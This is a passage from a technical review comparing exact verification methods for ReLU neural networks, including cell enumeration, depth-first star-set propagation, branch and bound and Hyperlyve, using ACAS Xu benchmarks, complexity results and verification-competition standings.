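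### The same four problems with a depth-first program

Bak and colleagues ran three single-threaded versions of their star-set program on the same four problems. The times below are in seconds.

| Network | Cells | Breadth-first | Depth-first | Depth-first, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₁,₇ | 500 | 8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| N₁,₈ | 393 | 6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| N₃,₈ | 654 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| N₅,₆ | 1,143 | 23 | 21 | 2 |

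Each running time includes about 0.6 seconds to start Python and load the script, so on the unsafe networks the depth-first search itself took about 0.1 seconds, compared with 5 to 7 seconds in breadth-first order. Both columns use the same strategy and differ only in search order. Switching to depth-first order gave about the same speedup as replacing the face-lattice program with RPM.

RPM's 0.01 seconds is still shorter than 0.1, but users get an answer at once from either program, and these figures are too coarse to compare. Bak and colleagues give the start-up time only approximately and round the totals to a tenth of a second, so the search could have taken almost no time.

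On the safe networks, search order made almost no difference, but the optimisations made the depth-first program about ten times faster. They mainly reduce the number of LPs and don't change the set of paths. Because optimisations alone had such a large effect, it is hard to attribute a twofold difference between RPM and the face-lattice program to their strategies.

Vincent and Schwager used a laptop with a 3 GHz Intel i7-3540M processor, while Bak and colleagues used a newer laptop with a 2.7 GHz Xeon E-2176M. Both groups solved their LPs with the same free library, GLPK, so the choice of solver doesn't explain any difference in speed.

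Optimised layer-by-layer propagation was faster than RPM at certifying the two safe networks, even allowing for the difference in hardware. The optimised program took 1 and 2 seconds, and RPM took 20 and 32. Even if we round the optimised program's times in RPM's favour, the newer laptop would have to be about 13 times as fast per core to explain the difference, which is not plausible for two laptops with similar clock speeds. The plain depth-first program took 12 and 21 seconds, which was roughly level with RPM, since a newer processor could account for that gap on its own.

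### How easy are N₁,₇ and N₁,₈?

Other methods also found unsafe inputs in these networks almost immediately. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a cell enumerator that identified the networks that violate property 3 after examining one cell of each. Yang and colleagues also tested ReluVal, which bounds the outputs by interval arithmetic and splits the input set where the bounds are too loose. They started it in a mode that quickly searches for counterexamples, and it took 0.03 seconds on each network.

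*UR4NNV* (2024) presents a method that passes a polytope through the network. Wherever a neuron would split the polytope, the method chooses one half at random and keeps a simpler polytope inside that half. The network can produce every output the method reaches, so an unsafe output proves a violation. If a pass finds none, the method starts again from the input set. Five versions of the method each ran 20 times on N₁,₇, and all 100 runs found an unsafe output on the first pass, in about 0.2 seconds or less.

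The obvious explanation is that a large part of each input set is unsafe. Vincent and Schwager do not report how large, but their result offers some evidence. If the cells containing unsafe inputs filled only a tenth of each input set, a random starting point would land in such a cell on both networks only once in a hundred tries. So if the starting points were random, these cells probably fill much more than a tenth of each set, though some of the inputs in them may be safe.

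The property's intended scope also supports this. Katz and colleagues did not apply property 3 to these two networks, for which "clear of conflict" may be the right advice. If so, the networks give the advice that the property forbids because they learned the original table correctly, and they would probably give it often.

Estimating the share of unsafe inputs by random sampling is easy, since running 10,000 inputs through such a small network takes a fraction of a second. Proving bounds on that share is much harder. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) compares three methods on aircraft networks, using a variant of property 2 in which "clear of conflict" must not be the best advisory. One of them, a branch-and-bound tool, ran out of time on every network.

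### Violations that take longer to find

Early stopping looks less effective on property 2, which forbids "clear of conflict" from having the highest score. Bak and colleagues' optimised single-threaded program took 0.7 to 175 seconds (median 7) to find a counterexample on each of the 39 networks that violate the property.

On network N₅,₃, the program took 141 seconds to find a counterexample to property 2. Property 1 has the same input set and holds on this network, so certifying it required following every path, which took 143 seconds. The search for the counterexample must therefore have covered nearly all the paths, and stopping early saved only about two seconds. On N₁,₆, the slowest case, the search took 175 seconds, compared with 445 for all the paths, so it had covered about two fifths of the work.

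Cell enumeration does not generally avoid this. N₅,₃ has 125,749 cells in this input set, and RPM would need about an hour to process them all at its rate on the 2013 laptop. Xu and colleagues' enumerator found a counterexample within 10,000 cells for most of the networks that violate property 2. At the same rate, RPM would take about five minutes to process 10,000 cells, compared with a hundredth of a second for N₁,₇.

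Property 7, which forbids strong turns on N₁,₉ when vertical separation is large, was even harder to check. Bak and colleagues' search through hundreds of millions of paths took 5,948 seconds on 12 threads to find a violation. RPM would need about five weeks to enumerate 100 million cells on the old laptop used to test it. Neurify, a faster successor to ReluVal, found a violation in 804 seconds. *UR4NNV*, which follows random paths, found none within its one-minute limit.

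One method can take hours to find a violation that another finds in seconds. Property 8 requires N₂,₉ to continue advising a weak left turn or to advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters. Katz and colleagues needed 40,102 seconds, more than 11 hours, to find a violation with Reluplex. Bak and colleagues' program found one in 0.7 seconds, most of which was start-up time. On N₅,₃ and property 2, Yang and colleagues measured 89 seconds for Reluplex and 13,524 seconds for ReluVal, but ReluVal was much faster on most other networks that violate property 2.

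### What determines the time to a counterexample

Suppose an input set has K cells, U of them contain unsafe inputs, and a program processes the cells in random order. On average, it reaches the first unsafe cell after

(K + 1)/(U + 1)

cells. The running example has five cells and one unsafe cell, so the average is three. For network N₁,₂ and property 2, Yang and colleagues found 45,606 cells, of which 104 contained unsafe inputs. In random order, the first would turn up after about 430 cells on average.

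Depth-first search took longer than this. In seven versions of Bak and colleagues' program, finding a counterexample on N₁,₂ took 5 to 6 per cent of the time needed to follow all the paths, excluding start-up time. That corresponds to roughly 2,300 to 2,700 cells. A search in random order would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of needing so many. The likely reason is that unsafe cells lie close together, so whole branches of the tree contain none. A depth-first search that enters such a branch has to finish it before moving elsewhere. RPM faces a similar problem if it starts far from the unsafe cells.

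Bak and colleagues' tests with 12 threads show how much depends on where a program looks first. On the safe networks, 12 threads made the search for violations of property 2 between four and five times as fast. On the unsafe networks, the effect varied widely:

| Network, property 2 | One thread | 12 threads |
|---|---|---|
| N₅,₉ | 61 s | 1 s |
| N₂,₇ | 30 s | 0.9 s |
| N₅,₃ | 141 s | 24 s |
| N₃,₆ | 2 s | 5 s |

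Twelve threads on six processor cores cannot do 60 times as much work as one thread, so on N₅,₉ one of them must have entered a branch with unsafe inputs that the single thread reached much later. On N₃,₆, the single thread happened to choose a better order. A single measured time to a counterexample is therefore weak evidence of how long a program would take from another starting point, and the same applies to RPM's two results.

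The number of unsafe cells affects how long enumeration takes to find a violation, whereas the volume of unsafe inputs affects how long random testing takes. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that at least 2.35 per cent of the inputs violate property 2 on N₂,₇. Random testing should therefore find a violation within about 43 tries on average, and 200 tries have a more than 99 per cent chance of finding one. Bak and colleagues' plain depth-first program took 506 seconds on this network, and the optimised version took 30. Both were far slower than a few hundred evaluations of the network, because they worked through many small cells in parts of the input set that contained no violations.

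### Searching for counterexamples before verification

It therefore makes sense to look for a counterexample with a faster method before starting an exact one. Random sampling is the simplest, and NNV's competition entry usually begins with it. A gradient-based search can find rarer violations by adjusting each sample to bring the output closer to an unsafe one. For property 3, the output is unsafe when the score for "clear of conflict" minus the lowest of the other four scores is zero or less. The search starts from a random point and repeatedly moves it in the direction that lowers this difference fastest, resetting any input that leaves its allowed range to the nearest limit. The scores are affine within a cell, so the direction usually changes only when the search enters another cell or a different one of the other four scores becomes the lowest.

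The search can get stuck. In the running example, y is 0 on four of the five cells, so the gradient there is zero and the search has no direction to follow. From any point inside the fifth cell, where y = x1 + x2 − 1.5, the search moves to the corner (1, 1), which is unsafe. The fifth cell fills 1/32 of the square and the unsafe triangle only 1/128, so following the gradient makes a random start four times as likely to lead to a counterexample. If no start succeeds, a complete method is still needed to determine whether a counterexample exists.

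*UR4NNV* measured how much time such a first step can save, using random paths instead of gradients. It was tested on 44 problems from the aircraft benchmark, 43 of which had violations. The random search alone found 39 of these. Sending only the remaining problems to Reluplex cut the total time by 76 per cent, from 280,901 to 65,946 seconds. With Marabou, the saving was 79 per cent.

The paper reports a time saving of 88 per cent for NNV's exact method, but the underlying times look wrong. It gives 38,537 seconds for the three networks that violate property 3, whereas Yang and colleagues measured 14 seconds in total for NNV on the same three.

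The savings are also high because in almost every test problem the network violated the property. On a safe network, the first search finds nothing and only adds time. With the paper's one-minute limit, it would add 42 minutes to checking the 42 networks that satisfy property 3. Yang and colleagues' program checked that property on all 45 networks in 511 seconds, so the first search would have to be much shorter than a minute to be worthwhile here.

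A short search would have been enough to find the violations in N₁,₇ and N₁,₈. If every program in Vincent and Schwager's table had started with such a search, all of them would probably have reported both violations in a fraction of a second, and the difference between RPM and the face-lattice program would have disappeared.

### What four problems can establish

The four results show that RPM works on networks of this size and can report a violation as soon as it finds one. They do not show that cell enumeration finds violations sooner than depth-first propagation, because the table includes no depth-first program and its two unsafe networks are so similar that they count as little more than one observation.

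The two safe networks are a better basis for an estimate because RPM's time per cell was nearly the same on both. However, they are small cases. The median for property 3 across the 45 networks is 1,305 cells, and N₁,₁ has 70,631. At 29 milliseconds per cell, RPM would take about 34 minutes to certify N₁,₁ on the old laptop.

According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), that year's aircraft benchmark had 186 problems, with a limit of 116 seconds each. RPM could process about 4,000 cells in that time on the 2013 laptop. That would be enough to certify property 3 on 28 of the 42 networks where it holds, but not to certify property 1 or 2 on any network, because the input set for those properties contains at least 39,810 cells on every network.

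A fair test would build both strategies into one program with the same LP solver and stopping rule, start each search from many different points, and report the number of cells processed as well as the time. This could separate the number of cells a strategy needs from the time it spends on each. Both strategies have to cover all the cells to certify a network, so only the time per cell can differ. Bak and colleagues' optimised program certified property 2 on N₄,₂, with 484,555 paths, in 597 seconds on one thread, or about 1.2 milliseconds per path. RPM took 28 to 30 milliseconds per cell on slower hardware.

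## What shortens a proof that no unsafe input exists?

A proof of safety has to account for every allowed input, so an exact method must go through every cell in the input set, wherever it starts and whatever order it searches in. Proving a network unsafe takes only one unsafe input, which can be confirmed by running the network once.

Proofs are also harder to check than counterexamples. According to Ladner and colleagues, the organisers of the annual verification competition run every reported counterexample through the network themselves, but they have no comparable test when a program reports that a property holds, so a mistake can go unnoticed. One benchmark, SoundnessBench, exposes programs that wrongly certify a network by including hidden counterexamples that the usual searches are unlikely to find. The organisers eventually want to require programs to output proofs.

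### Verification is hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an unsafe input is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which short evidence can confirm a "yes", and here the evidence is the unsafe input. "Complete" means that if some method could answer this question in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, then every question in NP would have such a method. Most researchers doubt that one exists. When the network is safe, the answer is "no", and no short evidence is known that would always confirm it.

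The SAT ReLU benchmark in the 2026 competition shows where the difficulty comes from by turning 3-SAT formulas into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs between 0 and 1, one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons, and two outputs.

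Such a network can work as follows. For the clause above, one neuron computes ReLU(q − p − r). With 1 for true and 0 for false, this is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of all the clause neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The other 2v neurons rule out inputs between 0 and 1. For each input x, two of them form

ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5),

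which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output adds up these terms. If "unsafe" means that the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0, the network has an unsafe input exactly when the formula has a solution. The largest formulas have 100 variables, so certifying such a network means proving that none of 2^100 choices works.

Counting the cells is even harder. Stargalla and colleagues prove that it is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, under all six definitions of a linear region. The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, which ask how many solutions exist rather than whether one exists. For networks with two or more hidden layers, they also show that no polynomial-time method can estimate the number to within an exponential factor, unless common assumptions in complexity theory are false. A program therefore has no fast and reliable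 way to predict how long a full enumeration will take. However, a proof of safety does not require the number of cells, and some methods certify many cells without visiting each one.

### How far a small number of inputs helps

A network with d inputs and k hidden layers of at most n neurons has at most about n^(kd) cells. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026), enumeration solves the verification problem in roughly that many steps, times a polynomial in the network's size. For fixed d and k, the number of steps is polynomial in n, but the exponent can be very large. For an aircraft network with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, the bound is 50^30, or about 10^51, but the actual number of cells for property 2 on N₄,₂ is 484,555.

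A better method would have a running time equal to some function of d multiplied by a polynomial in n whose exponent doesn't depend on d. Computer scientists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if it has such a method. One example is deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives two different inputs the same output. For this problem, the factor that depends on d is (d + 1)^d, which is 7,776 for d = 5, however many neurons the network has.

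Verification is probably not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs. Froese and colleagues consider one of its simplest forms, whether a network's single output is ever positive. With one hidden layer, this question is already W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, which rules out fixed-parameter tractability unless a standard assumption is false. With k hidden layers it is W[k]-hard, and researchers believe that higher levels of this hierarchy contain harder problems. If the number of layers can grow, the question is NP-hard even for networks with one input.

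### LPs per cell

RPM solves up to one LP per neuron to find each cell's facets. With the bounding-box shortcut, it solves about 40 per cell for an aircraft network. Layer-by-layer propagation doesn't need to find facets, because the two halves of a split always make up the original set.

Propagation also shares its early work, since one sign test on a set applies to all the cells that descend from it. N₄,₂ has 484,555 cells and 300 neurons. If the number of sets grows by the same factor at each neuron, that factor is about 1.045. Adding up the sets at every neuron then gives 10.9 million sign tests, or about 22 per cell. At two LPs per test, that makes about 45 LPs per cell, close to RPM's 40. If most splits happen in the later layers, propagation needs fewer LPs per cell.

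Sharing saves less when there are few cells. For the 654 cells of N₃,₈ and property 3, the same estimate gives 46 tests per cell. Sharing alone therefore does not make propagation much faster than RPM with its shortcut. This fits the measurements, in which a plain depth-first program and RPM took about the same time on the safe networks that both ran on.

### Ways to solve fewer LPs

The large speedups came from avoiding LPs. Bak and colleagues added one improvement at a time to their depth-first program and ran each version on the same 180 aircraft problems. The table gives the number solved within ten minutes, counted from their full results, and the times in seconds for two safe problems on network N₁,₁. Each row includes the improvements above it.

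| Version | Solved | Property 1 | Property 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first, tests whether each half is empty | 124 | over 600 | 526 |
| Finds the lowest and highest z instead | 131 | 399 | 232 |
| Stored sample point | 147 | 166 | 116 |
| Zonotope check | 147 | 159 | 80 |
| Early bounds | 152 | 129 | 58 |
| Contraction of the zonotope | 166 | 50 | 58 |
| 12 threads | 180 | 10 | 12 |

The program stores one sample point from each set and moves it through the network with the set. If a neuron's z is positive at that point, z can be positive in the set, so the program needs only the LP for z's lowest value. If z is negative there, it needs only the LP for the highest. When an LP shows that the set must be split, its solution becomes the sample point for the half that doesn't contain the stored one. Storing sample points let the program solve 16 more problems, a larger gain than from any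 other change to the single-threaded program.

**Zonotope check.** A zonotope is a star set whose coefficients only have to stay within a box. For each star set, the program also keeps a zonotope with the same centre and directions, which ignores the inequalities that splits have added. The zonotope contains the star set, so if a neuron cannot change sign on the zonotope, it cannot change sign on the star set. Finding the range of z on the zonotope takes no LP. To find the maximum, the program sets each coefficient to the limit that makes z larger and adds up the terms. It finds the minimum the same way, using the limits that make z smaller.

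In the running example, the plain program makes seven sign tests and solves 14 LPs. A sample point at which no tested z is 0 reduces the number of LPs to seven. The zonotope check then settles three of the four tests at the third neuron. For example, in the set where only h1 is on, z is α1 − 1.5, and α1 is at most 1, so z is at most −0.5. Only four LPs remain, and each leads to a split.

The zonotope check made the program faster on many easy problems but did not help it solve any additional ones. On property 1 and N₁,₃, the time rose slightly, from 485 to 496 seconds. A set on a long path has been split many times, so a zonotope computed without those splits can be much larger than the set, and its range then nearly always includes 0.

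With early bounds, the program tests every neuron in a layer as soon as a set enters the layer, instead of waiting until it reaches each one. If a neuron cannot change sign on a set, it cannot change sign on any part of that set. If the set then splits at ten other neurons in the layer, one test replaces up to 1,024, one for each piece. However, the program has to recompute the ranges of the undecided neurons after each split.

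**Contraction** shrinks the zonotope's box after each split to fit the new inequality. In the running example, α1 and α2 both start with a range from −1 to 1. On the way to cell 111, the first two splits raise both lower limits to 0. The third requires α1 + α2 ≥ 1.5, which raises both lower limits to 0.5, since neither coefficient can exceed 1. The program computes each new limit from a single equation.

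Bak and colleagues also tried using LPs to find the smallest box. This accounts for all the inequalities together, but it takes two LPs per input after every split, or ten for an aircraft network. The LP version solved 157 problems, compared with 166 for the simpler one. For property 3 on N₁,₁, it took 103 seconds instead of 58.

### More processors

The last 14 problems, all for property 1, needed more than one thread. Bak and colleagues measured the speedup from parallel processing on property 2 of N₄,₂, a problem with 484,555 paths. The test took 655 seconds with one thread on the laptop, 125 seconds with 12 threads on the laptop, and about 15 seconds on a server with 48 cores.

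Doubling the number of cores roughly halved the time on both machines, because the threads rarely wait for each other. When a thread runs out of work, the others give it some of their unfinished sets. Even with every core in use, about 90 per cent of the computing time went into processing sets.

Using more cores reduces the time a proof takes but not the work it requires. All the versions in the table follow the same paths when they certify a network, so a problem with a thousand times as many cells would still take roughly a thousand times as long.

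### Certifying many cells at once

Over-approximation avoids this because it does not separate the cells in the first place. One over-approximation without unsafe outputs certifies them all.

Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give a small example that shows how tight such a set can be. The network has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and it outputs

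ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x).

The network outputs the larger of its two inputs, x and y. Neither input exceeds 1, so the output doesn't either. The network has two cells, which meet along the line x = y.

Interval arithmetic finds a range for each neuron separately. Both terms can reach 1, so it gives an upper limit of 2, although they can never both be 1 for the same input. A linear bound is tighter because it keeps track of the inputs. The first term is simply x. The second never exceeds (y − x + 1)/2, the straight line that joins the ends of the ReLU's graph as y − x goes from −1 to 1. The output is therefore at most

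x + (y − x + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2,

which is at most 1.5. If outputs of 1.6 or more were unsafe, this one calculation would certify both cells. If the limit were 1.4, the result would be inconclusive.

NNV's approximate mode does something similar with star sets. Instead of splitting a set, it keeps one star set that contains both halves. Bak and colleagues found that this certified 68 of the 180 aircraft problems, about half of the 135 that are safe. The exact program was also fast on all 68. The biggest time saving was on property 3 and N₃,₃, where the approximate mode took 1.2 seconds and the exact program took 3.1.

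### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, we can split the input set and bound each part separately, which is called branch and bound. Suppose outputs of 1.4 or more are unsafe in the two-input example. Splitting the square at x = 0.5 gives an upper bound of about 1.17 for the left half and 1.33 for the right, so two bounds complete the proof. A program keeps splitting only the undecided parts until it has certified every part or found a counterexample. The number of parts it needs therefore depends largely on how close the network's outputs come to the unsafe set.

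Neurify, which Bak and colleagues ran on the same laptop, works on this principle. It computes bounds with a form of interval arithmetic and uses gradients to decide where to split. Properties 1 and 2 have the same input set, so they show how the requirement itself affects the time. On N₁,₁, the score for "clear of conflict" always stays below 1, while property 1 allows it to reach 1,500. Property 2 compares the scores with each other, which leaves much less room. The times are in seconds:

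| Network | Property | Path enumeration, 12 threads | Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|
| N₁,₁ | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| N₁,₁ | 2 | 10 | 0.6 |
| N₃,₃ | 1 | 84 | 1 |
| N₃,₃ | 2 | 83 | over 600 |
| N₄,₂ | 1 | 124 | 3 |
| N₄,₂ | 2 | 125 | over 600 |

Both properties hold on all three networks. Path enumeration takes almost the same time for each property because it visits the same cells. Neurify takes at most a few seconds when a coarse bound is enough, but on N₃,₃ and N₄,₂ it could not certify property 2 in ten minutes. It was faster on property 1 for all 45 networks.

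On property 9, by contrast, path enumeration was faster. It certified the property in 88 seconds by going through all 338,600 cells, whereas Neurify took 393 seconds. ERAN, which combines over-approximation with mixed-integer programming, took 318 seconds. It first divided the input set into 6,300 parts, a number its developers had chosen for this problem, and the 318 seconds do not include the time they spent finding that number.

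The implementation mattered even more than the choice between these methods. NNV's exact mode follows the same paths but took 12,576 seconds, about 140 times as long as Bak and colleagues' program. A comparison of only NNV and Neurify would suggest that branch and bound was much faster on this problem.

Bak and colleagues' path enumeration program could handle image networks with thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs when the allowed changes were small enough. For larger changes, the number of paths soon became too great, and they expected over-approximation with refinement to work better.

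### Choosing better cuts

Splitting one input at a time can be very inefficient. Return to the two-input example and suppose that every output above 1 is unsafe. The network is safe, but the bound has to be exact to prove it. If we halve the range of x again and again, always keeping the part next to x = 1, the upper limit after n halvings is

(2^n + 2)/(2^n + 1).

This gives a limit of 1.33, 1.20 and 1.11 after the first three halvings, which gets closer to 1 but never reaches it. Hjort and Rezine show that restricting y to a range such as 0.9 to 1 does not help, because y − x can still be positive or negative near the corner (1, 1).

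A single cut along x = y is enough to complete the proof. The network outputs y on one side, where the second neuron is on, and x on the other, where it is off. Neither x nor y can exceed 1. The cut is the boundary between the two cells, so layer-by-layer propagation would make the same cut.

Hjort and Rezine's program, DCut, looks for such cuts in deeper networks without first fixing the state of every earlier neuron. It bounds a neuron's z from below and above with two linear functions of the inputs. Where the lower bound is positive, the neuron must be on, and where the upper bound is negative, it must be off. Between these two regions there may be a strip where the neuron is still undecided. DCut therefore divides the input set into up to three parts and computes new bounds for each. It records which neurons are already settled and uses that information to improve later bounds.

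DCut needed fewer parts than ReluVal, Neurify's predecessor, on 93.5 per cent of the aircraft problems. On one property 3 problem, it certified the network with 64 parts, compared with 33,000 for ReluVal. On one property 1 problem, it used 17,532 parts, compared with 621,592 for ReluVal.

But DCut was faster on only 11.6 per cent of the problems. ReluVal's bounds need only simple arithmetic, while DCut solves LPs to find whether each part is empty and how far it extends. These LPs are small because they involve only the inputs, but they still take longer than many of the splits they avoid. DCut finished about 91 per cent of the problems in under ten seconds, so there was often little time to save. The comparison would be more informative with a current verifier in place of ReluVal, which dates from 2018.

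*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes a way to use linear bounds that takes less computation. It removes inputs that a bound has already certified and continues with the rest. In the two-input example with a limit of 1.4, the first bound was (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.4 only if x + y is at least 1.8. Neither input can exceed 1, so both must be at least 0.8. On this smaller square, y − x lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the new upper bound is 1.1. This is below 1.4, so the proof is complete without any splitting.

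This is the same kind of calculation as contracting a zonotope, but it shrinks the set of inputs still to check instead of a set that contains one star set. *Clip-and-Verify* also uses the linear constraints to tighten the bounds on neurons inside the network. It runs on a graphics processor without an LP solver, which avoids the most computationally demanding part of DCut. The method is part of α,β-CROWN, whose developers report that the method can cut both the number of subproblems and the running time by more than half when they verify neural Lyapunov functions.

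### Results from the verification competitions

α,β-CROWN, which uses branch and bound, won the annual competition in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and again in 2026. The last column gives the number of properties each program reported as proved in the 2026 main track, which had 3,373 problems, some safe and some unsafe.

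| Program | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Proofs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 1,982 |
| vibecheck | – | 2 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 1,586 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 1,639 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1,028 |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | 878 |
| SuperSimple | – | 9 | 544 |
| nnenum | 6 | 11 | 683 |

Ladner and colleagues attribute the best results to linear bounds computed on graphics processors within a branch-and-bound search. Most of this computation is matrix multiplication, so one processor can work on many parts of the input set at once.

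Konstantin Kaulen's SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that searches for a counterexample, then computes linear bounds over the whole input set, and returns "unknown" if the bounds are too loose. Without any branching, it produced a little over a quarter as many proofs as α,β-CROWN.

These standings do not rank the two exact strategies. No team described its program as a cell enumerator, and nnenum, which grew out of Bak and colleagues' path enumeration, now combines that method with several levels of over-approximation. The competition gives equal weight to every benchmark, including image classifiers with thousands of inputs, so a program that skips many benchmarks, as nnenum did, scores badly. The organisers also counted 58 of nnenum's results as incorrect or missing a counterexample, and the penalty for an incorrect result is 15 times the points for a correct one.

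Two of the 2026 benchmarks show what still makes proofs long. Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but more of its neurons can switch within the input set, which makes the same property harder to prove. The other benchmark uses image classifiers trained to be easier to certify. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 runs ended without an answer. On the worst of the six networks, about one run in seven ended this way.

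## Can the two strategies be combined?

Cell enumeration must keep a record of the cells it has visited, unlike layer-by-layer propagation, but it also finds the facets of every cell. Yarbrough and colleagues combine the two strategies in Hyperlyve, which processes the network one layer at a time and crosses facets to find the cells that each layer creates.

The two strategies can be combined because the cells of successive layers form a tree. The first layer divides the input set into cells, the second layer divides each of those into smaller cells, and the cells of the last hidden layer are the cells of the whole network. Every cell lies inside exactly one cell of the previous layer, its parent, so a program can search inside one parent without knowing what lies inside the others.

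*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* used this tree in 2021. Its algorithm searches the first-layer cells breadth-first. Whenever it finds one, it searches the second-layer cells inside it, keeping a separate queue and record for each parent cell. It finds neighbours by flipping one neuron at a time and solving an LP to check whether the new activation pattern has a cell. Hyperlyve instead finds neighbours by crossing facets, and it divides the parent cells among many processors.

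### Searching inside one parent

The first of Hyperlyve's two algorithms finds the cells that one layer creates inside one parent:

1. It multiplies out the weights of the earlier layers, whose on/off states are fixed inside the parent. Each neuron of the new layer then has a flat boundary there.
2. It finds a first cell, puts it in a queue and starts a visited set with its activation pattern.
3. It takes a cell from the queue and crosses each of its facets, except those on the parent's own boundary. At each crossing it flips the neuron that switches there, together with any others in the layer that have the same boundary.
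4. If the resulting pattern is new, it adds the pattern to the visited set and solves an LP for the largest ball that fits inside the new cell. If the radius is practically zero, there is no cell and it drops the pattern.
5. Otherwise it computes the cell's facets and vertices, adds the cell to the queue and passes it on, so that another processor can start on the next layer. It then returns to step 3 until the queue is empty.

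Crossing a facet is simpler in Hyperlyve than in RPM, which also has to update the neurons in later layers. Neurons in the same layer do not affect each other, and Hyperlyve computes the later layers' formulas inside each new cell. The second-layer neuron with z = |x1|, which the first version of RPM's rule handled incorrectly, causes no difficulty. Its boundary, x1 = 0, is a side of both parents, so Hyperlyve never crosses it in the second layer.

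For step 5, Hyperlyve uses QHull, an established convex hull program, and gives it the centre of the ball as a point inside the cell. QHull turns each half-space into a point and computes the convex hull of these points. The hull's corners correspond to the cell's facets, and its sides correspond to the cell's vertices. One LP and one hull computation therefore replace a separate LP for each half-space. In an aircraft network, a parent with ten facets and a layer of 50 neurons give 60 half-spaces, compared with 300 for the whole network. QHull's worst-case running time rises steeply with the number of inputs, and Yarbrough and colleagues expect LPs with RPM's bounding-box shortcut to become the better choice as that number grows.

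In the running example, the first search divides the square into four quarters. The third neuron cuts only the quarter where both inputs are positive, so that quarter has two children and the other three have one each. Hyperlyve builds nine cells, four in the first layer and five in the second, while RPM builds the final five. In the worst case, the first layer creates all the cells, and Hyperlyve rebuilds them all in each later layer.

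### Working on many parents at once

The second algorithm manages a pool of workers. Each worker takes a parent cell, searches the next layer inside it and returns the new cells to the pool as further tasks. Cells of the last hidden layer go directly to the user's chosen test.

The combined method takes the order of the layers and the independence of the subtrees from layer-by-layer propagation, and the facet crossings, queue and visited set from cell enumeration. Each visited set covers only one parent. Workers processing different parents can never reach the same cell, so they do not need to share a visited set, and each worker can discard its own after finishing a parent.

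How much memory this saves depends on the network's shape. With one hidden layer, the only parent is the input set, so its visited set contains every cell and one worker must enumerate them all. In deeper networks the visited sets are smaller, but new cells waiting for a free worker also take up memory. Yarbrough and colleagues do not report how much memory Hyperlyve used.

### Enumeration times

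Yarbrough and colleagues ran Hyperlyve, RPM and Relucent on a 64-core processor with a limit of one hour. The times are in seconds:

| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Cells | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 1 | 640 | 236 | 2.7 | 105.2 | 4.6 |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | timeout | timeout | 77.6 |
| Lorenz Lyapunov | 3 | 48 | 8,222 | wrong result | 19.8 | 4.8 |
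| Stanford Bunny | 3 | 48 | 31,168 | 97.2 | 71.5 | 5.2 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 | 8.0 |
| SIS6 Lyapunov | 6 | 24 | 284 | wrong result | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 128 | 734 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| Rejoin | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | timeout | timeout | 940.2 |

The paper's headline claim that Hyperlyve is more than 150 times faster than competing tools comes from a comparison with Relucent on the ACAS Xu network. On the same network, Hyperlyve is about 44 times faster than RPM. RPM was faster than Hyperlyve on L-Index and LunarLander, and Relucent was faster on SIS6. All three have fewer than a thousand cells, and Hyperlyve took 4.6 seconds on each, so most of that time is probably fixed overhead.

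The 64 cores could account for Hyperlyve's whole advantage over RPM. RPM's published algorithm processes one cell at a time, so if it ran on one core, it used about 350 seconds of processor time on ACAS Xu. Hyperlyve used up to 8.0 × 64 = 512 seconds. If 4.6 of its 8 seconds of running time were fixed overhead, the enumeration itself used at most about 220 seconds of processor time, and Hyperlyve would be at least 1.6 times as fast per core. A single-core run would show whether Hyperlyve is faster per core, but Yarbrough and colleagues do not report one.

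Using 64 cores cannot fully account for the 150-fold speedup over Relucent. At least a factor of 2.4 must come from the algorithm or its implementation, and more if Relucent also ran in parallel. Ordinary cell enumeration can also use many cores, since Gaines and Bi spread theirs over 32 processors. The tree makes parallel enumeration easier because the workers do not have to share a set of visited cells.

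The comparison does not include a layer-by-layer program. Hyperlyve took 0.2 milliseconds per cell on ACAS Xu, or just under 0.1 without the apparent fixed overhead. Bak and colleagues' layer-by-layer program took about 0.03 milliseconds per path on a different aircraft network, using 48 cores. Hyperlyve also does more work on each cell because it finds facets and vertices, which propagation never has to do. For a plain safety check, which needs neither, the older program was probably faster.

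### Checking a Lyapunov function cell by cell

Yarbrough and colleagues built Hyperlyve for a task that does need facets and vertices. Suppose a system in state x moves with velocity f(x) and has an equilibrium at the origin. A Lyapunov function V for this system must be positive away from the origin and decrease as the system moves. V changes at the rate ∇V · f(x), where ∇V is its gradient, so this rate must be negative. In Hyperlyve, V is a ReLU network, and a counterexample is a state that violates one of the conditions.

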